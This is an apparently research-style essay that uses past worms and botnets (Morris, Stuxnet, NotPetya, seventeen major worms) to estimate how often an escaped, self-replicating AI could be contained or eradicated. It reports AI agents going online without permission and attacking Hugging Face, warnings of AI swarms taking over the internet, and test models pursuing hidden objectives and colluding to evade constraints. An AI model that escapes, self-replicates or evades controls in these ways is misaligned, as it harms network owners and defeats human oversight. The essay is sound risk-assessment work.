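# Escaped worms and botnets as a reference class for uncontainable AI

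## Worms, botnets and the idea of a reference class

A computer worm is a program that copies itself from one computer to another on its own. People have released worms onto the internet since the Morris worm of 1988, and some kept spreading long after their authors lost the ability to stop them. Risk analysts are interested in that record because there is no similar record for artificial intelligence, and they want to know how likely it is that nobody could remove an AI system that began copying itself across the internet.

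In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, warned that a swarm of AI agents might seize computers across the internet within six to twelve months. *Anthropic CEO says AI swarm could 'take over the entire Internet'* (Franzen, 2026) reported that he had in mind a more capable version of the agents behind an incident that summer, when internal OpenAI systems went online without permission and attacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. He called the result "a persistent botnet", and Tom's Hardware used the word "botnet" in its headline, *Anthropic CEO warns of AI-driven botnet 'swarm' taking over the entire internet*. *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet* (Sabin, 2026) reported that security experts doubted this was feasible. A month later two Anthropic researchers, Zhou and Freeman (2026), wrote in *AI models may be capable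 of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* that small AI models may be months away from copying themselves across cheap household devices, and that such a replicator would be hard to shut down because it has no central point to switch off.

Most of this dispute is about whether an outbreak could start. Whether one would be "persistent" is a separate question about how outbreaks end, and past worms and botnets provide some evidence on that.

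### One infection from release to cleanup

Suppose that a cheap brand of home router has a software flaw, and that 100,000 of these routers are online. Security researchers call such a flaw a vulnerability, and the code that takes advantage of it an exploit. In *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, a study for the Centre for the Governance of AI, Halstead and Righetti (2026) point out that finding a vulnerability and writing an exploit are distinct tasks that need different skills.

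Our imaginary programmer builds the exploit into a program that, once running on a router, searches for other routers with the same flaw and copies itself onto them. That makes it a worm. A virus, in the narrower sense, attaches itself to a file and spreads when somebody passes the file on. The distinction is not always clear. Many early worms, Halstead and Righetti note, arrived as email attachments and mailed themselves to everyone in the address book only after the recipient opened them. The router worm spreads without anyone having to open a file.

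He releases it from a single router at noon on Monday. If the number of infected routers doubles every three hours, there are 256 by noon on Tuesday, and there would be about 65,000 by noon on Wednesday if there were still enough uninfected routers left. Real malware has reached this scale. Mirai, which took over cameras and other household devices in 2016, infected more than 65,000 devices on its first day and more than 600,000 at its peak, according to 字母榜's *阿莫迪所说的“僵尸网络”到底有多恐怖？* (2026), a Chinese-language column on botnets.

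So far the worm has only spread. Its payload, the part of the code that produces the effect the author wants, determines what else it does on a machine. Here the payload makes every infected router contact a command server, which sends it instructions. The author now has a botnet, a set of infected machines that an operator can command together. One router can do little damage, but fifty thousand sending traffic to the same website can knock it offline, and people pay for that service. In March 2026 the US Department of Justice and German and Canadian police took action against four botnets whose operators had been selling access to infected devices. According to 字母榜, the four included more than three million devices in total, most of them cameras, video recorders and Wi-Fi routers whose owners went on using them as usual.

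On Friday the manufacturer of our router publishes a patch, a software update that closes the flaw. The patch prevents new infections on routers that receive it, but it may leave an existing copy of the worm running. Many owners will never install it, since few people think of routers as needing updates. Still, over the next weeks the number of infected routers stops growing, at which point the worm is contained.

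Meanwhile, defenders get a court order that gives them control of the internet address the routers have been contacting, and they direct it to their own server, called a sinkhole. Infected machines now contact the sinkhole instead of the author's command server, so defenders can count them, and they count 80,000. The author can no longer give the botnet orders, but any unpatched router within reach is still at risk because the worm never needed those orders to copy itself.

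The sinkhole can also take away the author's ability to recall the program, which matters a good deal for the AI question. A recall means that the author stops or removes the released copies by his own action. Before the sinkhole went up, he could have changed his mind and sent an instruction to stop. With the command server gone, he can no longer stop the program unless he wrote in a kill switch, a condition in the code that makes it stop spreading or running. WannaCry, the worm that hit computers around the world in 2017, contained one by accident.

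The remaining cleanup is slow, and most of it is done by people who have never heard of the worm. They throw old routers away, reset them, or get a new one from their internet provider. If the number of infected machines has a half-life of six months, the 80,000 become 20,000 after one year, 5,000 after two and about 80 after five. The last copy disappears after roughly eight years. The worm is eradicated only then, when no working copy is left running on any machine outside a laboratory. A steady half-life is a simplification, and a single router forgotten in a storeroom can delay eradication. Conficker, a worm from 2008, is the standard example of this slow decline.

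Whether the router worm counts as a loss of control depends on the definition. Its author lost control of it within days. Defenders stopped its growth within weeks, but for eight years nobody could have promised that it was gone. An analyst has to choose a definition before counting cases.

### Reference classes and base rates

Suppose a woman who lends books to her friends wonders whether she will get the next one back. She could judge the friend's character, or she could recall that 5 of the 20 books she has lent over the years never came back. Those 20 loans are her reference class, a set of past cases she considers similar enough to the new one to forecast it. The base rate is the share that ended in a loss, here 5 out of 20, or 25%. She can then adjust that figure for what she knows about this friend, but she starts from a count, which her mood is less likely to distort than her impression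 of the friend's honesty.

If two of the 20 books are still out, she doesn't know whether they will be returned, so the eventual share of losses could be anywhere from 25% to 35%. Statisticians call unfinished loans like these censored cases. A worm that is still running on the day of the count is also a censored case.

The choice of class also matters. If the new borrower is a colleague, perhaps only the eight loans to colleagues should count. This smaller class is a closer match, but one lost book more or less changes the rate by more than 12 percentage points. Worms involve the same trade-off between the closeness of the match and the number of cases. Halstead and Righetti write that between 1998 and 2005 individual hackers regularly launched worms that infected thousands to tens of millions of systems, but that better security has since made this much harder, and the recent major attacks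 have come from states. An analyst who wants many cases will therefore rely mostly on the early years, when defences were weak, because few cases involve modern defences.

Now a friend asks to borrow the woman's bicycle. She has never lent a bicycle, so she has no base rate for it. She can guess, or she can start from her rate for books and adjust for the differences. People rarely forget that they have borrowed a bicycle, which argues for a lower figure, but thieves steal bicycles more often than novels, which argues for a higher one. Her adjustment is still a judgement, but she can name the differences behind it, and someone else can dispute them one at a time.

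*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls the assessment of loss-of-control risk "much more of a predictive pursuit than an empirical science". Researchers must not cause a real loss of control in order to study it, so they work with stand-ins. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) gave each of 13 leading AI models a risk score and then placed them in contained scenarios, which covered behaviour such as undermining rival agents, pursuing hidden objectives and working with other AI systems to get around constraints. The scores had a correlation of 0.84 with the models' average failure rates. That is good evidence that the score predicts misbehaviour in simulations, but it doesn't show how hard a real escape would be to undo, because the experimenter can end a contained scenario at any time.

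Worms and botnets are a stand-in of another kind. They really did get loose, on real networks, with real people trying to remove them.

People often compare uncontainable AI to malware, but mostly without counting cases. *You can't just unplug superintelligence*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that nobody has ever eradicated malware by pulling a plug, and that a more powerful intelligence would hardly be easier to control. But malware in general persists because people keep writing more of it. An escaped AI system corresponds to one particular worm, so the relevant question is whether such a worm persists after its release. The security researcher Rohlf (2024), a sceptic, complained that fears of self-replicating AI rarely rest on any analysis of similar autonomous systems, the limits they ran into, or the economics. He has a point, and the obvious reply is a list of cases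 with known outcomes, whichever view it supports.

### Why AI risk assessment needs the number

Irreversibility is part of what "loss of control" means. In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) reserve the term for scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes it as having no clear path to regaining control. An escape that engineers can clean up in an afternoon meets neither definition. An assessor who wants to use the term therefore needs some way to tell how hard a prospective escape would be to reverse.

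The distinction matters most for self-replication. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) defines this as an AI agent deploying a complete, working replica of itself on other machines without human supervision. The replica must include the model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), the application code and the software environment it runs in. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), once a system can do this reliably, measures such as shutting down servers become ineffective, and humanity may pass a "point of no return". Landymore's article for Futurism, *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*, similarly warns that the day is near when no one could shut down a rogue AI. Both warnings more or less assume that nobody can remove a program with many copies. Past outbreaks can show how often that has been true of simpler programs.

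The chance of an irreversible escape in a given year is the chance of an escape multiplied by the chance that an escape, once it has happened, cannot be undone. If the chance of an escape is a hypothetical 2% and half of all escapes are irreversible, the yearly risk of an irreversible escape is 1%. If only one in twenty is irreversible, the risk is 0.1%. Two assessors who agree completely about the AI system and its safeguards can therefore reach risk estimates that differ tenfold because they disagree about how often an escape can be undone.

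Research has concentrated on the first factor. Bengio and colleagues organise their discussion around whether AI systems have the capabilities to undermine control, a propensity to use them, and a deployment that gives them the opportunity. These mainly affect whether an escape occurs, although the capabilities would also affect what happens afterwards. The gaps in the evidence they list include the lack of detailed threat modelling and of estimates of uncertainty.

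Halstead and Righetti provide a detailed model of how much economic damage would follow if AI helped people write worms like WannaCry. In their scenario, the worm itself is ordinary software. They exclude worms designed to build botnets and worms that change their own code after release, a group in which they place Conficker. Those limits are sensible for a study of damage to data, but the excluded cases are among the most interesting for someone worried about an AI system that is itself the worm.

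Governments would need the second factor quickly. In a crisis exercise that RAND, the American research organisation, has described, players advising the US President learn about a week into the game that a cyberattack came from uncontrolled AI agents, which are spreading through the world's digital infrastructure with no known motive. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, a RAND paper by Vermeer (2025), examines three extreme responses: a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse, a shutdown of the global internet, and specialised AI tools used against the rogue system. The first two would do enormous harm, so they make sense, if ever, only when ordinary patching and seizure of servers will fail. An adviser who doesn't know how often those ordinary measures have worked has no basis for saying that they will fail.

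### What has to be estimated

The first of three quantities to estimate is the chance that a release ends in lost control. This base rate is the number of past releases that ended that way divided by the number of releases in the reference class. Both numbers are harder to settle than they look, since a worm that died out within hours may have left no trace.

The second is the time to eradication. Recording only whether control was lost would treat a worm that lingered for six months the same as one that is still running after fifteen years. How long the last copies survive could matter more for an AI system than it did for the router worm, whose last 80 copies bothered almost nobody, because a few surviving copies of a capable model might be enough to start again.

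The third is the correction for AI, which differs from traditional worms in some ways that make it harder to contain and others that make it easier. Defenders can stop a traditional worm by patching the flaw it exploits. The research group CleverHans, which has built a prototype AI-driven worm in an isolated network, argues that this remedy fails against a program that can find and exploit different flaws as it goes. But a large language model is much bigger than a worm, and security experts quoted in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* observe that moving hundreds of gigabytes across a monitored company network would probably generate a lot of suspicious traffic. Size is much less of an obstacle if the model is small enough for a television box, which is the case that worries Zhou and Freeman. Even they expect such a replicator to spread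 slowly, taking days to double, compared with three hours for the imaginary router worm.

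## Deciding what counts as lost control

People say a program has "escaped" to describe several different failures. Its author may be unable to recall it. It may reach machines the author never intended it to. Defenders may be unable to stop it spreading, or they may stop the spread but fail to find the last copies. It may also do damage that remains after every copy is gone. Any of these can happen without the others, so each needs its own test.

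### Five outcomes and a test for each

Each of these questions has a yes-or-no answer. "Yes" means that control held in that respect, and "no" means that it failed.

1. Recall: after the release, could the author stop or remove the copies by his or her own action?
2. Target: did the program stay on the machines that the author meant it to reach?
3. Containment: did the number of infected machines stop growing within thirty days of the program's discovery?
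4. Eradication: within a year of the discovery, had the last working copy outside a laboratory stopped running?
5. Harm: once the program was off a machine, could the owner restore what it had damaged?

The two time limits are a matter of judgement, but without any limit every worm would count as contained and eradicated. Every outbreak eventually stops growing, if only because it runs out of vulnerable machines, and every infected computer is eventually scrapped. Thirty days is roughly enough for a manufacturer to publish a patch and for careful owners to install it. Readers who prefer ninety days can reassess the cases with that limit. The clock starts at discovery because nobody can fight a worm they don't know about, although this leaves out the time a well-hidden program spends undetected.

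The recall question is about whether the author could have stopped the worm, since many authors never want to. The harm question excludes the hours people spend on cleanup, because lost time can't be recovered and every worm would fail if those hours counted.

Two accidents from the 1970s show that whether a program does harm and whether it can be recalled are separate questions. Researchers at Xerox PARC, a laboratory in California, built programs that moved between office computers to do useful work. Spafford (1991), a computer scientist at Purdue University, writes in *The Internet Worm Incident* that these were the first programs of this kind to be called "worms". One night a faulty worm crashed machines all over the building. The researchers had prepared a stop signal for such an emergency, and it worked, so the worm passes on recall despite the crashes. In 1975 the programmer John Walker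 gave his guessing game ANIMAL a routine that copied the game into every directory its player could write to, and people carried it to other companies on tape. ANIMAL damaged nothing, so it passes on harm, but it fails on recall because Walker had no way to get those copies back.

### The Morris worm

Robert Tappan Morris was a first-year graduate student at Cornell University when he wrote the worm now named after him. According to *United States v. Morris* (1991), the Second Circuit's ruling on his appeal against a criminal conviction, his goal was to demonstrate how inadequate the security of computer networks was. Spafford, who had helped to fight the worm, argued that nobody could infer a motive from the code. Fifteen years after the release, in *A Failure to Learn from the Past*, Spafford allowed that Morris's conduct since then fitted his claim of good intentions, but noted that Morris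 had never explained himself in public. There is less doubt that Morris wanted the worm to spread widely across the internet without attracting attention. On the evening of 2 November 1988 he released it from a computer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), so that nobody would trace it to Cornell.

Each extra copy of a worm on a machine takes up computing time and makes the worm easier to notice, so Morris made his worm check whether a machine already had a copy before installing another. But defenders could then block the worm by programming their computers to report a copy that wasn't there. So he had the worm install itself anyway every seventh time a machine reported a copy. He expected restarts to clear the extra copies, because the worm ran only in memory and people typically shut their computers down every week or two.

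Whether this works depends on how often the worm reaches the same machine. With seven arrivals a day, a computer would gain one extra copy a day and might have ten by its next restart, which is tolerable. The actual rate was far higher. Spafford records that on the first night, a computer in the University of Chicago's physics department logged more than 225 infection attempts from Cornell alone between midnight and 7.30 in the morning. If a copy had already been running each time, the one-in-seven rule would have added 32 more. Princeton's main computer crashed, and at the University of Utah the load on one machine, a measure of how many programs are waiting for the processor, rose to 100, when anything below 10 was normal.

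Spafford thought the exception was probably the primary cause of the overload. *With Microscope and Tweezers* (Eichin and Rochlis, 1989), written by members of the MIT team that analyzed the worm, also reports errors in the check. If several copies reached a clean machine within a few seconds, most of them could become immune to later checks. Even a copy that was due to quit kept guessing passwords for a while first. Eichin and Rochlis also point out that the overload exposed the worm. With a working check, it might have stayed hidden for much longer, and the cleanup would have begun with many more machines to search.

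Morris soon saw that the worm was copying itself much faster than he had expected, but he couldn't stop it because the code had no mechanism to halt the spread and there was no command server from which to send an order. The worm included a routine to send a single byte to a computer at Berkeley, possibly to keep count, but a programming error prevented anything from arriving.

He turned to a friend at Harvard, Andy Sudduth, who posted an anonymous warning to a mailing list for network specialists at 3.34 on Thursday morning. One of its three steps for stopping the worm dealt with a flaw that most of the people fighting it didn't learn about until that evening. The warning would have saved them most of a day, but many sites had switched off their email to keep the worm out, and a relay computer on the message's route was offline for most of the crisis. Eichin and Rochlis report a twenty-hour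 delay there, but the time stamps they print show it was almost two days. The warning reached MIT at 5.59 on Saturday morning, when most sites were already clean.

The message was a request for other people to remove the worm from their own machines. Even if it had arrived at once, they could have ignored it, so it would not have been a recall.

Programmers stopped the worm without Morris's help. Keith Bostic at Berkeley sent out the first patch just before six on Thursday morning, about thirteen hours after the worm's release. By late that night, programmers at Purdue had published a simple trick that blocked infection, and the Berkeley group had posted patches for both software flaws the worm exploited. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, reported in *Virus Highlights Need for Improved Internet Management* (1989) that most sites had removed the worm by Friday evening. It credited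 university experts with most of the work and said the government's own staff played a small part.

Commercial manufacturers were much slower. More than a month after the outbreak, several had reportedly not supplied patches for the two flaws. Officials of one company told GAO that a single fix required about twelve patches, because the company sold several types of computer with several versions of the operating system. They also said it had to check each patch for new errors. The company didn't know who some of its customers were, because they had bought their machines through contractors. Many sites relied on researchers to look after their computers part-time, and some sites had not reconnected to the internet almost a month after the outbreak.

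None of this kept the worm alive for long. According to Spafford, network monitors kept recording infection attempts, apparently from surviving copies, until early December. Restarting a machine erased its copy of the worm, so any copies are unlikely to have survived much longer. There is therefore good reason to conclude that the worm was eradicated, even though many of the flaws were still open when it died out. The harm was also reversible. GAO found that the worm had not destroyed or altered any files, and that the losses were computer time and staff time. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory estimated its own losses at $100,000.

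The best-known figure about the Morris worm is that it infected 6,000 of the 60,000 computers on the internet. The 60,000 came from a talk at an engineers' meeting in October 1988. Two MIT staff members mentioned that number to a Boston television crew and estimated that the worm had infected 10% of MIT's 2,000 computers, which Eichin and Rochlis call "a pure guess". Journalists then got the 6,000 by applying the 10% to the whole internet.

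GAO objected that other sites did not have the same proportion of vulnerable machines as MIT. It cited a Harvard researcher who had surveyed users over the network and estimated 1,000 to 3,000 infected machines. In 1991 Spafford put the figure at less than 5% of machines, which would be fewer than 3,000, but his later paper gives a range of 3,000 to 6,000. Someone at Stanford wrote that the worm had reached most of the campus's Unix machines and gave their number as about 2,500. If he was right, the lowest estimates for the whole internet are too low. The true total could be anywhere from roughly 1,000 to 6,000. An analyst comparing outbreak sizes should use that range, but none of the five answers depends on it.

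### Stuxnet

The people behind Stuxnet wanted to reach a particular set of machines, whereas the Morris worm targeted any computer of the right type. Symantec's *Stuxnet Dossier* describes how Stuxnet changed the code on Siemens controllers, the small computers that run industrial machinery, only where it found a specific configuration, and hid the changes from the operators. Halstead and Righetti class it as an attack on Iranian nuclear centrifuges, and the United States and Israel reportedly developed it.

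Because the computers that engineers use to program such controllers are often not connected to any outside network, the attackers made their program copy itself across local networks and onto USB sticks, so that somebody would eventually carry a copy to the right machine. They did limit its spread somewhat. For instance, a copy on a USB stick deleted itself after its third infection. Symantec suspects that they considered infections elsewhere acceptable.

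The worm also infected many computers elsewhere. Each copy recorded the computers it had passed through, and Symantec used these records from 3,280 samples to reconstruct how the worm spread. It traced about 12,000 infections to ten starting points in five organisations, all with a presence in Iran. The worm had passed through 1,800 network domains along the way. Symantec's explanation is that it spread through the five organisations' connections with their partners.

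Symantec also counted infected machines by monitoring traffic to Stuxnet's command servers. Between 20 July and 29 September 2010 it saw about 100,000, in more than 155 countries. Roughly 60% were in Iran, so some 40,000 were outside the country. The count leaves out computers that couldn't reach the internet, probably including the ones the attackers cared about most.

Whether the worm was contained is harder to judge, but the answer is "probably no". The security company VirusBlokAda reported it on 17 June 2010, about a year after the earliest known sample. New infected addresses in Iran kept appearing in Symantec's data until 22 August, 66 days after that report, and probably stopped only because Iran had blocked connections to the command servers. The answer is uncertain because a new address is not always a new infection, since a machine may have carried the worm for months before Symantec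 first saw it.

Stuxnet's creators were much better able to recall their worm than Morris was. Their command servers could send new code to infected machines, copies on the same local network could update one another, and the worm could uninstall itself. For about a year, they might have been able to remove a large share of the copies, but not all of them, because instructions would not have reached isolated machines. After Stuxnet was discovered, defenders redirected the addresses of both command servers, and its creators could no longer send it instructions.

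Stuxnet's developers also gave it an expiry date. When a copy installs itself, it checks the computer's calendar and exits without infecting the machine if the date is later than 24 June 2012. This kill switch could be expected to end Stuxnet's spread without any later action from the developers, which a recall would have required.

Copies of Stuxnet were still running in 2013 and 2014. Kleissner & Associates, a Czech security firm, acquired two of the worm's command-server addresses and pointed them at a sinkhole. SecurityWeek's *Stuxnet Still Present in Some Organizations* (2015) reported that at least 153 different infected machines contacted it in those two years. Nearly half of them were in Iran. Six were linked to industrial control systems of the kind the worm attacks, according to The Register's *Super Stuxnet's SCADA slaves* (2015). The date check that Symantec describes is part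 of the installation routine, which is probably why copies already in place kept running. In 2015 the sinkhole logged more than 200 further infection records, with India now ahead of Iran. That isn't evidence of growth, because one machine can produce several records.

So Stuxnet was not fully eradicated, but few infections remained. The 153 machines amount to about 0.15% of Symantec's 2010 count, although the real number still infected must have been somewhat higher because the sinkhole could not detect computers without an internet connection. The 153 machines were set to receive instructions from addresses that now belonged to a security firm. In a passage quoted by SecurityWeek, the firm warned that a capable intelligence service or a skilled individual could seize the remaining infections and use them to cause considerable damage.

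Deleting Stuxnet from a computer does not repair a centrifuge, so it could not undo the harm to the intended victims. On other computers, the worm mostly took up space. The case also shows why harm is an awkward measure of lost control, because Stuxnet's creators wanted the physical damage. They presumably did not want a company in Belarus to find the worm, which would have been less likely if it had stayed on its targets.

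### NotPetya

In 2017 another state lost control of a worm, and this one did far more harm to bystanders. Halstead and Righetti describe NotPetya as a Russian attack on Ukraine that was supposed to confine the damage to that country but caused severe harm around the world. They put the economic damage at about $10 billion, ten times their figure for WannaCry. This is an order-of-magnitude estimate, and they consider many published figures for past worms unreliable. They think that with modest changes to the code, a worst-case version of either worm could have done something like $100 billion of damage.

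The attackers tried to limit NotPetya's spread by hiding it in an update to M.E.Doc, an accounting program that companies use for Ukrainian taxes. But foreign companies with offices in Ukraine used M.E.Doc too, and the worm could spread from those offices through the companies' internal networks to their computers in other countries. Stuxnet had escaped in much the same way, through ordinary business links between an intended victim and those it worked with. Both groups of attackers had tried to restrict their worm, and both seem to have known too little about their targets' connections.

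NotPetya took no orders from a command server, so its creators had no way to recall it. Containment is a probable "yes", though defenders deserve little credit, because NotPetya searched for new machines mainly inside the networks it had already entered and ran out of them within days. Eradication is an open question. Defenders had no command-server traffic to redirect to a sinkhole, and a damage estimate in dollars doesn't show whether a copy is still running. On harm, the answer is clearly "no". NotPetya encrypted files and demanded a ransom, but its creators had no working way to decrypt them, so owners without a backup lost their data permanently.

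### The three cases compared

| Did control hold? | Morris worm (1988) | Stuxnet (2010) | NotPetya (2017) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | No | No, though a partial recall was possible until defenders redirected the command servers | No |
| Target | Yes, because the target was the whole internet | No | No |
| Containment within 30 days | Yes | Probably no | Probably yes |
| Eradication within a year | Yes | No | Unclear |
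| Reversible harm | Yes | No, at the intended site | No |

If "escaped" means that the author could not recall the program, the Morris worm, Stuxnet and NotPetya all escaped. If it means that nobody could eradicate the program within a year, Stuxnet escaped, the Morris worm didn't, and NotPetya might have. Three hand-picked cases can't establish an escape rate, but they show that the rate could depend heavily on the definition.

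Robert Morris could not control the Morris worm after releasing it, but strangers got rid of it in about five weeks. Stuxnet's developers had command servers, an uninstall routine and an expiry date, yet copies were still running at least six months after that date. An author's means of control are evidently a poor guide to how long a program will last. A single label for both cases would hide this. It would also hide that Morris lost control in the sense that matters least to everyone else. His inability to stop the worm left others on the network not much worse off, because they could stop it themselves.

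The result of the target test depends on how widely the author meant the worm to spread. Morris passes only because he was aiming at every machine his worm could enter. For an AI system that copies itself without permission, the natural target is the set of machines on which its developer chose to run it. The first working copy anywhere else fails the test, so failing it is a good definition of escape. Recall, containment and eradication concern whether people can undo the escape afterwards, with the developer taking the author's place.

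The *International AI Safety Report* counts control as lost only if regaining it would be extremely costly or impossible. The Morris worm shows that being unable to recall a program is not enough to meet this definition. Being unable to eradicate one may not be enough either. In 2014 nobody had eradicated Stuxnet, but few people would say that 153 machines reporting to a security firm were out of humanity's control. A program that defenders can neither contain nor eradicate comes much closer to the definition, and of these three worms only Stuxnet, in the months after its discovery, looks like an example.

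## Building the list of cases

An analyst estimating a base rate needs more than three cases and should choose them without looking at how they ended. This is difficult with worms because people mostly wrote about the ones that defenders failed to contain. An analyst who lists every worm he has heard of will therefore include mostly outbreaks that weren't stopped early, and will overestimate how often defenders fail.

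### Seventeen major worms

The most useful existing list comes from research on insurance. Johansmeyer (2024), in *Perception Shapes Reality*, compiled 21 "catastrophic cyber events" from 1998 to 2017 to see whether any had been large enough to move financial markets, and found that none had. Halstead and Righetti cut the list to 17 worms. They dropped the Chernobyl virus, the bank-fraud program Zeus and the ransomware CryptoLocker, which were not worms. They also dropped Stuxnet, because they couldn't find the source of its damage figure and doubted that it had cost enough to qualify.

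The table combines their infection counts with Johansmeyer's damage figures from before he adjusted them for inflation. "Email" means the worm arrived as a message and usually needed the recipient to open something. "Direct" means it could infect a machine without anyone's help.

| Worm | Year | Way in | Systems infected | Claimed damage ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Melissa | 1999 | Email | about 100,000 | 1.3 |
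| ILOVEYOU | 2000 | Email | about 50 million | 9.1 |
| Klez | 2001 | Email | about 7 million | 19.9 |
| Code Red | 2001 | Direct | about 360,000 | 2.25 |
| Nimda | 2001 | Both | over 1.3 million | 1.1 |
| SirCam | 2001 | Email | about 2.3 million | 1 |
| SoBig | 2003 | Email | over 1 million | 36.1 |
| SQL Slammer | 2003 | Direct | over 75,000 | 1.1 |
| Swen | 2003 | Email | about 1.5 million | 9.2 |
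| Mimail | 2003 | Email | about 21,000 | 8.9 |
| Yaha | 2003 | Email | unknown | 11.1 |
| MyDoom | 2004 | Email | about 500,000 | 38 |
| Sasser | 2004 | Direct | 500,000 to 1 million | 0.5 |
| Storm Worm | 2007 | Email | 1 to 50 million | 10 |
| Conficker | 2008 | Direct | about 10 million | 9.1 |
| WannaCry | 2017 | Direct | about 230,000 | 4 |
| NotPetya | 2017 | Direct | about 670,000 | 10 |

To qualify, an attack had to hit a "significant" number of companies, and a public source had to put the damage at $800 million or more in 2023 prices. Johansmeyer never specified the number of companies. Halstead and Righetti, who asked him about it, suggest that more than 10 would plausibly count and more than 25 definitely would. Johansmeyer first considered a $1 billion threshold but lowered it to gain two more events, including Sasser.

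Nobody involved has much faith in the damage figures. Most come from news sites, company blogs and consultancies that didn't explain their methods, and Halstead and Righetti consider the two largest, for SoBig and MyDoom, substantial overestimates. They found that estimates for SoBig at a single congressional hearing in 2003 ranged from $500 million to $30 billion. Mimail's $8.9 billion works out at more than $400,000 per infected system, compared with about $15,000 for NotPetya, which made whole disks unreadable. Either Mimail's damage figure is much too high or its infection count is much too low.

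The dollar amounts matter even to an analyst who only wants to know how long worms last, because they determine which worms are on the list. The FBI put the damage from Melissa at $80 million, or about $160 million in 2023 prices, which is far below the threshold. *Rewriting History* (Johansmeyer, 2026), an updated version of the dataset, rejects that figure as an outlier and keeps Melissa on the list at $1.3 billion. It also raises ILOVEYOU from $9.1 billion to $15 billion, mainly because several sources repeated the higher number, though Johansmeyer concedes that they may have copied it from one another.

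The infection counts are better evidence that these were large outbreaks, but they are rough too. The highest estimate for the Storm Worm is fifty times the lowest. The figure of 670,000 for NotPetya is based on one anonymous expert, who estimated 500,000 infections in Ukraine from what he had seen while helping companies there. Halstead and Righetti scaled this up using a security firm's finding that Ukraine had three quarters of all infections. Such counts are precise enough to distinguish a worm that reached 50,000 machines from one that reached 5 million, but not to support much finer comparisons.

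### The worms that are missing

Three of the cases missing from the list are easy to add by hand. The Morris worm is missing because the list starts in 1998, and Johansmeyer suggests that later researchers look further back. Stuxnet, which Halstead and Righetti excluded, is also gone from the 2026 update. Mirai has never been on any version, although it infected more devices than Code Red or WannaCry, presumably because nobody published a large enough damage figure for it.

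A worm that infected forty machines in 2002 and died out over a weekend is much harder to add. Lowering the damage threshold would not help much because, as Johansmeyer points out, smaller events get little publicity and leave little data. Yet these short-lived worms matter more to a base rate than any famous case. Suppose that programmers release 1,000 worms and 950 die out within days. The other 50 make the news, and 20 of them are still running a year later. The persistence rate is 2% across all 1,000 worms, but someone who studies only the 50 in the news will conclude that it is 40%. This selection bias comes from leaving the short-lived worms out of the denominator.

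Antivirus researchers came closest to counting that denominator in the 1990s, because they collected every virus they could find and tracked which ones their customers had. In *The Real Virus Problem*, Bates (1993) reported that under 2% of known viruses were at large and causing trouble. He compared this with a survey of British computer programmers that the antivirus industry had no part in. About 520 people replied, and nine viruses accounted for some 80% of the infections they could identify.

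IBM had better data. Its researchers recorded every virus incident among several hundred thousand office PCs over six years. *Computer Viruses* (White, Kephart and Chess, 1995) reports that fewer than 10% of the thousands of viruses then known for these PCs had ever turned up in an incident. In the most recent year, ten viruses caused more than two thirds of all incidents. About a hundred others caused the rest, and most of those appeared only once. So well under 1% of known viruses had become common, and even the most common affected only a small percentage of computers. By July 1997 there were more than 10,000 known viruses, and *Getting Lucky* (White) reports that less than 5% of them had been seen anywhere in the previous year. The two percentages differ partly because the first covers six years and the second only one.

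Some of the viruses that failed to spread were badly written, but White noticed that many spread well in the laboratory, and that some were trivial variants of viruses that had gone around the world. He attributed the difference to luck. A new virus starts on one machine, and if the owner happens to reinstall everything that week, it is gone. In the simplest mathematical model of this process, a program that infects new machines twice as fast as people clean up the infected ones still dies out half the time if it starts from a single machine. The failures belong in the reference class because many had much the same code as the successes.

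These shares are still too low to use directly as the chance that a released worm will spread. Many known viruses were never released. Bates complained of people who wrote viruses for "research purposes" and passed them on to add to other people's collections. Researchers also missed many real infections. In *The WildList—Still Useful?*, Bontchev describes a virus called Groov that sent a file to his company's server each time it copied itself. The company received several hundred thousand of these files, evidence of tens of thousands of infected machines, but only two customers sent in a sample.

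Worms can also spread much faster than viruses. Most of the viruses in these counts travelled on diskettes or in shared files, and White and colleagues found that they took months or years to become widespread. A worm that finds its own targets can do that in hours, so people have less time to stamp it out by accident. A full count of released worms doesn't seem to exist. For later years, the closest figure is from F-Secure's *What's the deal with prevalence*, which reported that the company's users rarely encountered 99.7% of a random sample of malicious programs from early 2013. But that sample covered all kinds of malware, including programs that can't copy themselves.

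The share of escaped programs that persist should be calculated by dividing by the number that escaped. The previous section defined an AI system's escape as its first working copy on a machine where its developer had not chosen to run it. A virus that exists only in a researcher's collection has not escaped in this sense, so dividing by all known viruses would make persistence look too rare. The 17 major worms infected thousands or millions of machines, far more than escape requires, so dividing by 17 would make persistence look too common. The best match is the set of programs that reached at least a few ordinary users, whatever happened to them afterwards.

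The *WildList* covers that group for the years around 2000. In 1993 the antivirus researcher Joe Wells began this monthly list of viruses and worms that were infecting ordinary users. A program entered the main part of the list only after two participating experts had each found it and sent in a sample. The September 2002 issue (Wells, 2002) drew on 70 participants and has roughly 200 entries in its main part. Seven of the names in Halstead and Righetti's table appear there, and their variants make up 20 of the entries. The rest are mostly programs that few people now remember, such as Gokar, Aliz and Zoher.

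An analyst could draw thirty names from that issue at random, discard the ones that aren't worms, and find out what happened to the rest. This list would be much better than the usual one for estimating a rate, because experts selected the programs for having reached users, not for the damage they went on to do. It would still miss worms that died before two experts noticed them. The method also doesn't extend to the present. The malware on the WildList for April 2008 was largely old mail worms, according to eWeek's *The Anti-Malware Certification Problem*, and Kaspersky now analyses hundreds of thousands of samples a day, far too many for people to check by hand for a monthly list.

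### Fewer major worms since 2005

Thirteen of the 17 worms date from 1999 to 2004, which is about two a year. The other four came in the next thirteen years. Johansmeyer's 2026 update adds four events from 2023 and 2024, none of which was a worm.

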